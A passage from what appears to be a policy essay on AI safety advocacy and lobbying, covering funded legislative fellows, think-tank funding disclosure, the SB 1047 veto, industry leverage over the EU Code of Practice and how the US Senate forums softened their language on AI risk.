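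A funded fellow in a legislator's office is harder to judge than a lobbyist. The office gets expertise it could not otherwise afford, and the legislator can ignore the advice. The fellow may also work on chip exports or privacy and never mention extinction. The danger is that several offices take advisers from one small network and mistake their agreement for a consensus among experts. Ahmed and colleagues observed close-knit networks in AI safety, which gives some reason to worry about this. If members also recommend one another for jobs, legislators could end up with similar advice even if no donor planned it.

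To test whether funding changes advice, a researcher would have to compare what funded fellows and other advisers in similar offices recommended before and after joining. Public lists of fellows and their funders would make this much easier. Industry funding of think tanks should be public too, because officials who read a think tank's work have as much reason to know who funds it, and what the funders get in return, as senators have to know who pays their fellows. Companies that join the Centre for European Policy Studies, for example, pay €15,000–30,000 a year and can then join its task forces on EU policy and comment on its research priorities.

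### When a well-connected group loses

SB 1047 is an awkward example of the power of donors. Its supporters had enough influence to get a demanding bill through both houses of the California Legislature, but their money and connections were not enough to prevent Governor Newsom's veto.

ControlAI lost in a similar way when the British government opposed the proposals from the group's supporters in Parliament. American unions had guests at at least seven of the nine Senate forums and received encouragement. Each group had access to many people, but it either couldn't reach the person whose consent it needed or had nothing that person needed in return.

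Companies have often been in a stronger position because European officials wanted their signatures on the Code, and governments in London and Washington want to test their models. Google and Microsoft could therefore ask for a specific change on discrimination and hope to get it, whereas the civil society groups that objected could not put pressure on officials by refusing to sign. Companies do not win everything, however, and loss of control remained a compulsory subject even though they had private workshops with the European drafters.

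The Senate forums are also evidence against the idea that language changes mainly because the speakers change. The senators heard Bostrom's definition, several estimates of the probability of doom, and a warning from the head of MIRI. Their roadmap then listed the forum about doomsday scenarios as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The guests had not changed their words between the forum in December and the roadmap the following spring, so the milder title came from the senators and their staff. In Europe, where Bengio helped draft the text, a version of the older concern survived in it.
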